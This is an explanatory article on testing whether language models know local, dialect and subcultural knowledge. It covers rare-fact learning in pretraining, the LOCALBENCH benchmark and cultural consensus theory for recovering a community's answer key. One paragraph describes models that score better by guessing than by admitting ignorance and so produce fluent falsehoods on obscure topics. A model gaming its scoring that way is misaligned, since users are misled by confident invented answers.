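# Measuring whether language models know local and subcultural knowledge that is rare in their training data

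## Local and in-group knowledge, and why it is hard to test

Local and in-group knowledge is what most members of a small community know and most outsiders do not, such as the name people use for a street, the meaning of a dialect word, or the joke behind a phrase. For example, a resident of Benbecula, an island of about 1,300 people in the Outer Hebrides of Scotland, can immediately answer the question "Where is Stinky Bay?", but a stranger with an ordinary map could not. Stinky Bay is Poll na Crann, on the west coast near Griminish, where storms blow seaweed onto the beach and it rots in the sun, according to the online gazetteer scottish-places.info.

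Knowing a local place name can sometimes matter a good deal in an emergency. Britain's coastguard dealt with more than 33,000 incidents in 2020, and callers often use nicknames for places that no gazetteer lists. *Stinky Bay?*, a press notice from Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, describes a database that the two bodies built to handle these nicknames. Its replacement holds more than 9,500 names. A rescue team used one of them, the Tiki Head in Barmouth, to find a caller who had fallen on the beach and hurt a leg, according to Ordnance Survey's *New national vernacular mapping tool helps emergency services response*.

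A language model is an AI system that learns to produce text from a very large collection of writing. One question about Stinky Bay is not enough to test whether a model knows what the residents of Benbecula know, because a single right answer proves little and a wrong one is hard to interpret. The same problem arises with any *community*, meaning a group whose members share knowledge that most outsiders lack, whether they are connected by place, dialect or a common interest.

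### Three kinds of knowledge

Facts about a place describe something in the world that outsiders can check. Stinky Bay is a beach, and anyone who doubts this can visit it. Outsiders can also mark answers about shortcuts, nicknames of buildings and the history of a closed pub, once residents have explained which thing they mean.

Dialect words and idioms mean what they do only because enough people in a place use them that way, so an answer can be checked only against local usage. In Scotland, for example, a person who goes out for "the messages" is going to buy groceries. Dialect also carries information about the speaker. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google Research, gives "flat" for a home as a cue that a system could use to work out a user's background, and notes that the cue may conflict with others,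 such as an American internet address.

Subcultures, groups that form around an interest, also have their own language. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) describes three years of asking new models about USTC Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest with eccentric Chinese challenge titles, run by a student Linux group at Li's old university. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 could all list challenges from several consecutive years. The models improved quickly on an obscure subject, but the contest has an official online archive, which provided text for them to learn from and let Li check their answers. Most in-group knowledge has no archive. A list of titles also leaves out what each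 title means to people who were there, and knowing that is often what distinguishes members from outsiders.

Local facts, dialect and in-jokes overlap. A beach's nickname, for example, is both a fact about a place and a piece of dialect. The distinction matters because answers about dialect are harder to check than answers about places, and answers about in-jokes are harder still.

### Knowing a belief and sharing it

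Elder writes in *Britain's weirdest local nicknames* that the ghost of Crazy Mary apparently haunts Crazy Mary's Hole, a spot on the Suffolk coast. A model that can repeat this story when asked what the locals say has the local knowledge, whether or not it accepts that ghosts exist. The question "Does a ghost haunt Crazy Mary's Hole?" would test the wrong thing, because a sensible "no" would count as ignorance.

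Definitions of culture tend to combine a group's knowledge with its outlook. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models (2025)* defines culture as a group's beliefs, values, traditions and practices, and examines whether a model's responses fit the norms and values that the prompt's language implies. It is reasonable to want this from an assistant, but an assistant could adopt a group's outlook while knowing few of its facts, or know exactly what members think and still answer from a different outlook.

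Dev and colleagues are more helpful because they split what a model does with culture into separate abilities, including knowing it accurately and broadly, representing the variety of views within it, and adapting tone and content to the people present. A test of local knowledge is mainly about accuracy, which here means matching what members would say, even where they are wrong about history. Variety also matters, because a model can get the typical answer right and still be *flattening* the group, presenting it as more uniform or more stereotyped than its members are.

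### How a model picks up a fact

A language model consists of a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a program runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody enters facts into the model directly. At this stage, the model learns a fact only in the sense that, if enough passages mention Poll na Crann and Stinky Bay close together, one name becomes a likely continuation of the other.

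In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars, into the training data of OLMo, an open model, partway through its training. They measured the probability the model assigned to the key words after every training step. Each encounter with a passage raised the probability immediately, and part of the gain faded as the model trained on other text, but the gains accumulated over ten encounters. Repeating a passage word for word raised the probability more than paraphrasing it did, but that gain also faded faster, and the two methods ended with similar gains.

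This forgetting accounts for much of the difficulty with rare facts. A model sees a common fact again before the gain from the last encounter has worn off, but when a fact appears only twice in training, the gain has usually worn off by the second time. The models in the experiment had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and the larger ones gained more from each encounter. The speeds measured there will therefore not carry over to the models of 2026, though the mechanism plausibly does. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports a finding that fits this mechanism: accuracy on a question rises with the number of relevant documents in the training data.

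How often a fact appears in the training data matters, but so does whether it follows a pattern. A model can often use a pattern to make up for thin evidence. For example, it may never have read about a particular Hebridean hamlet and still guess that its name is Gaelic. Nicknames mostly follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) analyses such facts, using birthdays as its example. It argues that producing a true statement is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and that a model has no way to pick the right birthday from 364 wrong ones if nothing it read points to the date. From this it derives a lower bound. On patternless facts, a model fresh from pretraining should give false answers at a rate at least equal to the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, at least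 20% of the model's answers should be wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues think that ordinary scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance, however small *p* is. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models (2026)*, which treats cultural facts with little digital presence as a kind of rare knowledge, describes the resulting behavior, in which models frequently produce fluent falsehoods about poorly covered topics when they could have expressed doubt.

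Models of 2026 do know some obscure facts. Li put 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity to about 200 models. The strongest models answered nearly all the questions correctly at the easiest levels and roughly 22 to 28% at the hardest, including some lucky guesses. Yet even the hardest questions cover facts with a written record, such as founding years in a public database and the research fields of computer scientists with a few dozen citations. A nickname used only in conversation is more obscure than these facts.

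### Four difficulties for any test

Testing a language model on a community's knowledge is hard because there is no official answer key and members disagree. The model may also answer correctly by guessing or because the question appeared in a list in its training data, and testers don't know what that data contained.

Great Britain has no national authority for place names, according to Ordnance Survey's *Geographical names policy*. The national mapping agency relies mainly on local usage, and for hills and lakes it consults landowners, councils, park authorities and community groups. Test writers must also ask local people. *PhantomBench (2026)* notes that tests of factual accuracy generally require a verifiable truth, which is often unavailable for rare subjects. It instead asks about things that do not exist, so any confident description must be false. This detects invention but cannot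 show whether a model knows a real place. The alternative is to ask many members of a group the same questions and infer the shared answers from how far they agree. *Cultural consensus theory* is a family of statistical models that does this while also estimating each member's knowledge. The inferred answers form a *consensus key*, which is used in place of an official one.

However, members will not all agree. Some features have two names in local use, and Ordnance Survey may print both if both are common enough. Different places can also share a name. Elder lists a Stinky Bay at Pentire in Cornwall, for example, so the right answer depends on which community the question is about. When two residents give different answers, one of them may not know, or they may belong to groups with different answers. These cases need different treatment. *Cultural competence*, written D, is the estimated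 probability that a respondent knows the community's answer to a question rather than guesses it. The *single-factor test* checks whether one shared set of answers explains the agreement among respondents. If it does not, a test that scores everyone against a single answer key flattens the differences between groups.

Another problem is that outsiders can answer some questions about local knowledge. Almost anyone can make a decent guess at why Stinky Bay has its name, and many people who have never lived in London can say that the "Wibbly Wobbley Bridge" is officially the Millennium Bridge. Using published lists creates a subtler problem. Elder's collection of nicknames is on the open web, so it may well be in a model's training data. A model trained on it does know those names, but a test uses a few questions to estimate how much the model knows of everything else, and names quaint enough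 for a list of curiosities are a poor sample of the names nobody listed. A test needs *shibboleth questions*, which most insiders answer correctly and most outsiders do not. Finding them means trying questions on both groups and comparing the *insider pass rate* with the *outsider pass rate*, the shares of members and of non-members who get a question right.

Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the leading commercial models. *Exposure* is the amount of text in that data that is about a community, or that states a given fact about it. These two amounts can differ, because people may write a great deal about an island and never write down what its residents call the beach. *LMEnt (2025)*, which studied small models trained on Wikipedia, found that accuracy followed the number of passages naming both the subject and the answer more closely than it followed the subject's popularity.

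Without some estimate of exposure, a wrong answer could mean either that the model never learned the fact or that it failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, first by giving them the passage that leads up to the fact and then by asking plain questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95 to 98% of the facts when given the passage, but failed on between a quarter and a third when asked plain questions without time to reason. When a model answers wrongly but gives the right answer under another prompt or in another language, the error is an *access failure*. How common these failures are for knowledge from small communities is an open question. Calderon and colleagues warn that their result may not extend beyond Wikipedia, and for a beach nickname, the most likely explanation is still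 that the training data lacks it. A *control set* of matched questions about a well-documented group or the standard language also helps. If the model does badly on those too, its low score has little to do with the community.

### Why an ordinary benchmark does not solve them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions whose answers researchers settle in advance, which works well for facts such as capital cities. *LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026), one of the most ambitious attempts to build one for local knowledge, has 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, drawn from official statistics, local news and local Reddit forums. OpenAI's o3 model drafted the news and forum questions. Each had to have exactly one correct answer that the source supported, and could not ask for opinions. The model could summarise a view that residents shared only if the consensus was unambiguous. *LOCALBENCH*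 gives "What do people think about the schools in Adams County?" as an example of a question that fails these requirements.

The rules sensibly exclude questions with several defensible answers, since nobody could mark them, but this also removes disagreement from the test. "Consensus" here means that an AI model judged that several commenters in a thread had echoed one another, which is very different from asking a sample of residents. Two annotators checked 500 of the questions and mostly agreed with the automatic filter. This shows that the questions follow the rules, but not that people in the county would give the same answers.

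The questions also don't reliably separate insiders from outsiders. Of these, 6,120 come from official statistics, such as the percentage of a county's cropland that farmers fertilised in 2022. Someone who has lived there for sixty years probably wouldn't know that figure. Testing whether a model can recall such statistics is useful, but it is different from testing whether the model knows where Stinky Bay is. Gao and colleagues concede that their scoring may miss "locally grounded truth" and suggest involving people in future evaluations.

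Question writers, however careful, are limited by what they know. When Li asked GPT-5 for questions at set levels of obscurity, for example, about 82% landed in the two easiest levels regardless of the instructions. Writing questions from source documents avoids this limit, as it did for the harder questions in Li's set and for the county questions. Where a community has left few documents, its members have to supply both the questions and the answers.

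## Recovering a community's answers from agreement among its members

Suppose twelve residents of Benbecula each give the local names of forty beaches and rocks, and they disagree about some of them. The simplest way to settle the answers is to vote on each name, but this gives equal weight to someone who moved to the island last spring and someone who has fished off it for fifty years. It would make sense to give the second person more weight. The usual way to find out who knows most is to mark everyone's answers against a key, but nobody has a key for these names.

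Researchers can recover a community's answers by looking at who agrees with whom. People who know an answer all give the same one, while people who don't know it give different answers, so anyone who often agrees with the others probably knows a lot. Bernard writes in *Cultural Consensus Analysis* that under the right conditions researchers can "lose the answer key to a test" and retrieve it from the answers of the people who know most. Romney, Weller and Batchelder worked out those conditions and the calculation in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). Cultural consensus theory began with their model.

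They took some encouragement from the anthropologist J. S. Boster, who led Aguaruna people in Peru through gardens and asked at each plant what kind of manioc it was. When Boster repeated the test, the people who agreed most with everyone else also agreed most with their own earlier answers, which would have been hard to do by guessing.

### The table of answers and the assumptions

The calculation starts from the response matrix, a table of answers with a row for each person and a column for each question. Every question has L possible answers, so L is 2 for true-false questions and 4 for four-option multiple choice. The correct answers are unknown. The calculation estimates them, producing the consensus key, along with each person's cultural competence, D. A person with a D of .7 knows the answers to 70% of the questions and guesses at the rest.

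Romney and colleagues make three assumptions, one of which is *common truth*, meaning that the same answer key applies to everyone in the table. If the north and south of an island use different names for the same beach, a table that includes people from both ends breaks this assumption.

*Local independence* means that people answer separately, and that their answers resemble each other only because each person's answers resemble the key. This rules out group interviews. It is also hard to satisfy in a small place, where people learn from the same few neighbours. Boster found that Aguaruna women from the same family and residential groups had more similar knowledge of manioc than unrelated women did. If two sisters learned the same wrong name from their mother, their matching answers will raise the estimate of how much each of them knows.

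*Equal difficulty* means that each person's D is the same for every question. This is false of most real tests. Everyone on Benbecula knows where the airport is, but far fewer people could name a particular rock. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that even fairly large differences in difficulty did little harm overall. They still advise against relying heavily on the inferred answer to any one question, because the answers to a few odd questions can be wrong without any sign of it.

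They also assume, to keep the algebra simple, that people who don't know an answer guess evenly among the options.

### From matches to competence

A person can get a question right by knowing the answer, with probability D, or by not knowing it and guessing well, with probability (1 − D)/L. Adding these gives

P(correct) = D + (1 − D)/L

For example, someone with a D of .7 on a test with five options per question should score .7 + .3/5, or 76%. A tester with an answer key can calculate D from T, the share of questions a person gets right, using D = (LT − 1)/(L − 1), where L is the number of options per question. Here, a T of .76 gives a D of .7. Examiners have long used this correction for guessing.

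Without a key there is no T. But it is still possible to count how often two people give the same answer. There are several ways this can happen:

- Both know the answer, with probability D₁D₂.
- The first knows it and the second guesses it, with probability D₁(1 − D₂)/L.
- The second knows it and the first guesses it, with probability D₂(1 − D₁)/L.
- Neither knows it and both happen to guess the same option, right or wrong, with probability (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂)/L.

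When these are added together, most of the terms cancel, leaving

P(match) = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/L

This has the same form as the equation for a correct answer, with the product D₁D₂ in place of D. It can therefore be turned around in the same way. If M₁₂ is the share of questions on which the two people match, then

D₁D₂ = (L·M₁₂ − 1)/(L − 1)

The correct answers have dropped out, leaving only the number of options and the number of matches, both of which the tester knows.

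Estimating each person's competence takes at least three people, because many pairs of numbers have the same product. If two people match on 85% of true-false questions, their competences multiply to .70. They could both be at about .84, or one could know everything and the other 70%. Suppose three islanders answer 100 true-false questions. The first and second match on 86, the first and third on 77, and the second and third on 74. Corrected for guessing, these become D₁D₂ = .72, D₁D₃ = .54 and D₂D₃ = .48, where D₁ is the first islander's competence, and so on. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives D₁ squared, which is .81. So the first islander has a competence of .9 and the others have .8 and .6, all calculated without an answer key.

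With more people, there are far more equations than unknowns. Forty-one people form 820 pairs, which give 820 equations for 41 values of D. Because answers vary by chance, no set of values will satisfy every equation exactly. Romney and colleagues therefore use a form of factor analysis, a technique for explaining a large table of correlations with a few hidden quantities. Psychologists usually apply it to tests, to see whether one ability lies behind several scores. Here people take the place of tests, and the analysis uses just one factor. It estimates everyone's D together by finding the values whose products for each pair come closest to the corrected matches in the table, as measured by the sum of the squared differences.

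The single-factor test checks whether one number per person can reproduce the table reasonably well. If it can't, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

### From competence to the answers

The second stage uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Romney and colleagues illustrate it with two people answering one true-false question. The first person has a competence of .8 and the second .2, so, allowing for lucky guesses, they answer correctly with probabilities of .9 and .6 respectively. Before either answers, "true" and "false" are equally likely to be correct.

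Both people say "true". If the right answer is "true", the probability of this is .9 × .6 = .54. If the right answer is "false", both are wrong, which has a probability of .1 × .4 = .04. The probability that "true" is right is therefore .54/(.54 + .04), or .931.

The probability of the first person's answer would have been .9 on that person's word alone, and .857 if the second person had disagreed. The weaker informant therefore changes the probability only slightly, raising it by agreeing or lowering it by disagreeing.

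For true-false questions, the same calculation with any number of people amounts to a weighted vote. Each person's answer has a weight of ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)], where ln is the natural logarithm. A D of zero gives a weight of zero, a D of .2 gives about .41, and a D of .8 gives about 2.20, so it takes six people with a D of .2 to outvote one with a D of .8.

The weights treat the estimated competences as exact, although they are based on a limited number of questions. The resulting probabilities are therefore likely to be somewhat too close to 0 or 1, especially when the test is short.

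### Trying it on questions with known answers

Romney and colleagues tested this method on questions with known answers. They turned 40 general-knowledge questions of medium difficulty into true-false statements and gave them to 41 students in the student union at the University of California, Irvine. They estimated each student's competence twice, once from the matches between students, without using the answer key, and once from the student's actual score, corrected for guessing. The two estimates correlated at .93. The average was .54 without the key and .49 with it, so the agreement-based method slightly overestimated what the students knew.

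The recovered answer key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. Two classroom exams gave similar results for competence, with correlations of .978 among 60 psychology students and .89 among 35.

The method's one error was to classify as true the statement that Burton is the last name of the actor who played Spartacus. Kirk Douglas played him, but most of the students answered "true". Asking more students of the same kind would probably have made the wrong answer look more certain, because the method cannot detect a mistake that most people share. If everyone got every true-false question wrong, the table of matches would be identical to one in which everyone got every question right.

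The official key marks as true that Nero was the emperor who fiddled while Rome burned, which is a legend (fiddles did not exist yet). It also marks as false that Vesuvius destroyed Herculaneum in the year 79, which it did. The students' consensus agreed with the key on both. The method therefore recovered what educated Americans of the 1980s would say, which usually matched the facts. What people would say is the right key for a test of local knowledge, even where they are mistaken.

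*An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes* (Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder, 2014) applies a later version of the model to two American surveys and shows how much consensus can differ from fact. On 12 science questions answered by 916 people, the consensus key matched the scientists' answers every time. On a 25-question quiz about aging, answered by 1,167 people, it often differed from the gerontologists' answers. The paper's text gives the number of differences as nine, but its table of answers shows eleven. For instance, 775 people agreed that older people are lonely and 290 disagreed, but the experts marked the statement false.

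Giving more weight to competent respondents didn't reliably help here. It overturned the simple majority on three of the aging questions, moving towards the experts once and away from them twice. Competence in this model means knowing the group's shared answers, so when the group shares a stereotype, a person can score well by knowing the stereotype. Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder say that they are looking for social consensus and don't claim to find scientific truth.

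Someone who wants the true answer, rather than the community's answer, needs more information than votes. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that the consensus model uses only votes, and develops an alternative that also uses people's predictions of how others will answer. This could help with the Spartacus example, but it is less obviously useful for finding out what islanders call a beach.

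A more awkward objection is that these checks use the wrong sort of question. In the forum *Culture as Consensus* (1999), Aunger accepts that the model has clear assumptions and has done well on simulated data that modestly violate them, but he knew of no test using ethnographic data of its central claim to predict cultural knowledge robustly. Such a test is hard to design because the method is most useful where there is no independent answer key. The available evidence from the field is indirect. Besides Boster's repeated test, Romney and colleagues cite a study in Mexico by L. Garro, in which older women and curers agreed with each other about diseases more than younger women and non-curers did. This is consistent with agreement reflecting knowledge, though curers might also agree because they trained together.

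### How many people it takes

As a demonstration, Romney and colleagues also tried the calculation on only four of the 41 students, deliberately picking two who knew a lot and two who knew little. The estimated competences were .90, .76, .36 and .12, while those calculated from the students' actual scores were .80, .80, .35 and .25. The estimates were rough but mostly ranked the students correctly. The recovered answer key was correct on 37 of the 40 questions.

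All the errors came from the ten questions on which the students split two against two, where a simple vote can't pick an answer. The weighted vote got seven of these right by giving more weight to the stronger students. That is better than chance, but ten questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. The calculation made no mistakes on the 28 questions where its confidence was at least 99%.

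A researcher can use the model to work out how many people to ask. The number depends on the group's average competence, the confidence required before accepting an answer, and the share of questions that must reach that confidence. If the average competence is .7, nine people are enough to settle 95% of true-false questions at a confidence of .99.

The figure of nine can be checked with a short calculation. A person with a competence of .7 answers correctly with probability .85 and wrongly with probability .15, so each vote multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by .85/.15, or about 5.7. Reaching 99% confidence takes a lead of three votes, which brings the odds to about 182 to 1, because a lead of two isn't enough. Nine such people give the right answer a lead of at least three votes about 97% of the time. With seven people this falls to 93%, just short of the target.

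The following figures are for settling 95% of the questions. They show how quickly the number rises when people know less.

| Confidence required | Average competence .5 | Average competence .6 | Average competence .7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | 17 people | 11 people | 6 people |
| .99 | 23 people | 14 people | 9 people |
| .999 | 29 people | 17 people | 10 people |

The number of people needed does not depend on the size of the community. Nine people are under 1% of the population of Benbecula, and nine would also be enough for a town of a million if its residents shared the knowledge equally well. Needing so few people makes the method attractive for small groups. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, traditionally uses far more. One textbook that Romney and colleagues cite recommends 300 to 1,000 people, and some communities don't have 300. Romney and colleagues argue that they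 can use fewer because their assumptions are strict, agreement is high, and they only need to pick one answer from a few options.

They also warn against taking the numbers too literally. The numbers are minimums for true-false questions, calculated as if the average competence were known, when in practice it has to be estimated from the same answers. The table stops at .5 because the model probably doesn't suit groups that agree much less than that. But a mixture of experts and novices requires no more people than a uniform group with the same average competence.

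The number of questions matters more when there are few people. If two people match on 85% of 40 true-false questions, the standard error of that figure is about 5.6 percentage points. Correcting for guessing doubles it, so the estimated product of the two people's competences has a standard error of about .11. That is large when there are only a few pairs to average over.

Romney and colleagues repeated their general-knowledge test with fill-in-the-blank questions and found that each added about as much reliability as five true-false questions. Open questions make L, the number of possible answers, very large, so two people who are guessing rarely give the same answer. "What do people here call this beach?" is therefore a much better question than "Is this beach called Stinky Bay?" The tester has to merge different spellings of the same name before comparing answers, and must not count two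 blank answers as a match.

A weakness of open questions is that guesses are not really random. Two strangers at a beach covered in rotting seaweed might both guess "Stinky Bay" from the smell. The calculation would treat their agreement as shared knowledge, even though neither of them knew the name.

### Ratings and rankings

Some questions about local knowledge call for a rating or ranking rather than a choice between separate answers. Residents might rate how rude a word is from 1 to 7, or rank the pubs by how welcome a stranger would be. The 1986 model could not handle ratings or rankings, and the paper presenting it described rankings as a harder problem. When the paper reanalysed a Guatemalan study in which people had ranked diseases, it used only the yes-or-no sorting that came before the ranking.

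An informal version of the model works with ratings. The researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of people's ratings across all the items, instead of counting matches. The same one-factor analysis then gives each person a score, and the group's answer for each item is an average of the ratings that gives more weight to people with higher scores. This version doesn't correct for guessing, because people aren't choosing from a short list of options that they could get right by luck. Most statistical software can run this analysis.

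D has a less clear meaning in the informal model. In the original model, a D of .7 means that a person knows 70% of the answers, whereas in the informal one it means that the person's ratings follow the group's fairly closely. Correlation also ignores differences in level. If one resident rates every word two points ruder than another does, their ratings correlate perfectly, even though they may disagree about which words are fit for a child to hear.

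Later models correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, set out a formal model for answers on a continuous scale. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes two habits that models of this kind can separate from knowledge: marking everything towards the same end of the scale, and spreading answers out or bunching them together. Without such a correction, a person who knows the local scale of rudeness well but never uses the number 7 would look less knowledgeable than they are.

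### Allowing for hard questions and different ways of guessing

True-false tests have a similar problem because some people answer "true" whenever they are unsure. Two people who know nothing and answer "true" to everything will match on every question, and the original method would score both as knowing every answer.

In 1988 Batchelder and Romney proposed measuring agreement by covariance, which is zero for anyone who always gives the same answer. But this requires a key with equal numbers of true and false answers, which is hard to arrange when nobody knows the key. They also described how to let questions differ in difficulty. In 2003 Karabatsos and Batchelder published the first general method for estimating all this together, using Bayesian statistics. Oravecz, Vandekerckhove and Batchelder turned it into a program that non-statisticians can use in *Bayesian Cultural Consensus Theory*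 (2014).

Their full model gives each person an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, both between 0 and 1. The probability that the person knows the answer is

D = θ(1 − δ) / [θ(1 − δ) + δ(1 − θ)]

A person with an ability of .8 has a .8 chance of knowing the answer to a question of medium difficulty (.5). The chance falls to .5 for a hard question (difficulty .8) and rises to .94 for an easy one (difficulty .2). Each person also has their own probability of guessing "true" when they don't know. Fixing all the difficulties and guessing probabilities at .5 gives the 1986 model. If everyone also has the same ability, the result is a plain majority vote.

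The program estimates all of these at once. It draws thousands of possible sets of values, favouring those that fit the answers well, and so gives a range for each quantity instead of the single number the older method gave. When Oravecz, Vandekerckhove and Batchelder reanalysed the Guatemalan answers about which diseases are contagious, they put one informant's competence at about .93, with less than a 1% chance that it was below .7. They also found that people's guessing habits varied a good deal, although the average was close to neutral.

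It is less clear how much better the recovered answers are. In five simulations with 25 people and 50 questions of varying difficulty, the program got an average of 1.8 answers wrong, nearly always on very hard questions. In simulations with equally difficult questions and neutral guessing, both the program and UCINET, an older one, recovered every answer, and the Bayesian estimates of competence were only slightly closer to the true values. However, UCINET produced impossible negative competences in almost every run, which could lead a researcher to wrongly conclude that the group had no common answer key. All of these simulations generated answers from the model's own assumptions, so they test the arithmetic but provide little evidence about real people.

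For local knowledge, the most useful addition may be the option to say "don't know", because someone asked about forty obscure rocks will want to use it often. Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder give each person a willingness to guess, *b*. The person knows the answer with probability D. If they don't know it, they guess with probability *b* and otherwise say "don't know". The chance of a "don't know" is therefore (1 − D)(1 − *b*), which lets the model distinguish a cautious person from an ignorant one.

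In the science survey, counting every "don't know" as a wrong answer would have made the majority wrong on five of the 12 questions. Men and younger people also guessed more readily when unsure, so a scoring rule that rewards guessing would have overstated their knowledge. *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling for Test Theory Without an Answer Key* develops the general method for including characteristics such as age and gender in these models. A researcher could use it to check whether older residents know more of the old names or are just more willing to guess.

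Machine learning faces much the same problem, because the people who label training data also disagree. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024), which presents its own model for items of varying difficulty, reports that modelling the raters beats simple rules such as majority voting on every task it considers. This is encouraging for the general approach, although people usually have less at stake when labelling pictures than when naming their own street.

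These refinements account for differences in question difficulty and for unusual guessing habits. They don't correct for the two sisters who learned the same wrong name, because they still assume that people answer independently. Most also assume that everyone shares one answer key, though newer models can estimate several at once.

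## Checking whether a community shares one set of answers

The calculation that recovers a consensus key will produce one from almost any table of answers. If half the people on Benbecula used one set of names for the beaches and half used another, it would still give a single name for each beach, with a probability attached. Researchers therefore need to check that people share a key before relying on it, usually with the single-factor test.

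### What the eigenvalues measure

The test uses the same table of corrected matches that researchers use to estimate competence. Statisticians call these competence estimates loadings, and together they make up the first factor. The analysis then fits a second set of numbers to the agreement the first factor doesn't explain, and repeats this step with whatever agreement remains.

Each factor has an eigenvalue, the sum of its squared loadings, which measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. Dividing the eigenvalue by the number of people gives the factor's share of the variance. When everyone shares an answer key, the first eigenvalue is large and the others are small because they reflect only chance. For the 41 Californian students who took Romney and colleagues' general-knowledge test, the eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96. The first is about five times the second,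 and the rest are similar.

The loadings on the first factor should also be positive, because they stand for competence, and nobody can know less than nothing. A negative loading means that a person tends to give the opposite answer to the one that others agree on. One or two small negative loadings can arise by chance, but many of them suggest that people are using different keys or none. (Software sometimes puts a minus sign on every loading at once, which is harmless.)

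According to Romney and colleagues, a table can fail the test because the questions don't belong to one subject, because the people don't share knowledge of it, or because something else has gone wrong. The eigenvalues alone don't show which of these explanations is correct.

### Two questions about 27 diseases

Weller, one of the model's three creators, had interviewed people in a Guatemalan town of 21,000, who sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and then by whether they needed "cold" medicines. Writers on Latin America had often described the belief that illnesses and remedies are either "hot" or "cold" as culturally shared, much like beliefs about contagion. Romney and colleagues ran the single-factor test on both sets of answers.

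| | Contagion | Hot and cold | Hot and cold, subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24 | 23 | 12 |
| First factor's share of variance | .69 | .23 | .24 |
| Second factor's share | .08 | .20 | .22 |
| Third factor's share | .05 | .10 | .14 |
| Fourth factor's share | .03 | .10 | .13 |
| Negative loadings on the first factor | none | 11 | some |

The answers about contagion pass easily. The average competence was .82, and all 24 people agreed about nine of the diseases. For example, they all said that measles, whooping cough and smallpox were contagious and that arthritis and diabetes were not.

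The answers about remedies fail both tests. Two factors of similar size could mean that the town contained two groups, each with its own key, so Romney and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 12 people with positive loadings. If those 12 had shared a key, one factor should have dominated, but there were again two of similar size, and some of the loadings were now negative. Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases need hot or cold medicines, so there was no key to recover.

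A majority vote would not have revealed this. With 23 people and two possible answers, ties are impossible, so voting would have produced an answer for all 27 diseases. One of those answers, decided by 13 votes to 10, would have been that measles does not need cold medicine.

### How far the first factor should dominate

Most tables are less clear than these two, so researchers need a cutoff. In 1986 Romney and colleagues asked only that the first factor account for "several times" as much variance as the next. Now the usual rule is that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, lists this among the standard criteria but notes that one study claimed consensus with ratios of around 2.5 to 1.

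The ratio also depends on the number of questions. Gatewood (2014), in *Consensus Analysis's Undiscussed Sampling Issue*, simulated 30 people who shared one answer key, each knowing half the answers and guessing the rest, then analysed their answers to the first 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 questions. The average loading stayed close to the correct value of .5, but the ratio rose almost in a straight line as questions were added. In a short test, lucky guesses can match by chance and look like a second factor, and this effect weakens with more questions. Gatewood calls the ratio a "volatile indicator" and recommends using about 30 questions and reporting the average loading first.

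A more serious problem is that a divided community can pass the test. Suppose an island has two equal groups with equally competent members, and the groups' answer keys agree on 75% of a long list of true-false questions. Corrected for guessing, the agreement between the keys is *r* = .5. Ignoring chance variation, the ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*), which is exactly 3 to 1. All the loadings on the first factor are positive. The island therefore passes, even though its two groups disagree on a quarter of the questions.

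Smaller minorities are even easier to miss. If fifteen people come from the north of the island and five from the south, with the same two keys, and everyone knows 80% of their own group's answers, the ratio is now about 4.9 to 1. The northerners' estimated competence is .79, which is nearly right, but the southerners' is only .49, even though they know their own end of the island just as well. The weighted vote will then discount the southerners' answers because of this low estimate.

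Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, propose judging the model by how much better the answer key and competence scores predict people's actual answers than guessing does. This measure is easier to interpret than a ratio of eigenvalues. It could also reveal the southerners if the researcher checked the predictions person by person, because the model would keep predicting their answers incorrectly.

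### Finding the groups

*Residual agreement* can reveal a group that the ratio misses. It is the agreement between two people minus the agreement that the shared factor predicts, which is the product of their loadings. The figures for the imaginary island are below.

| Pair | Observed agreement | Predicted agreement | Residual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two northerners | .64 | .62 | +.02 |
| Two southerners | .64 | .24 | +.40 |
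| One of each | .32 | .39 | −.07 |

The southerners' large residual agreement shows that they have something in common that the northerners lack. If they simply didn't know the answers, they would agree with each other as little as they agree with everyone else.

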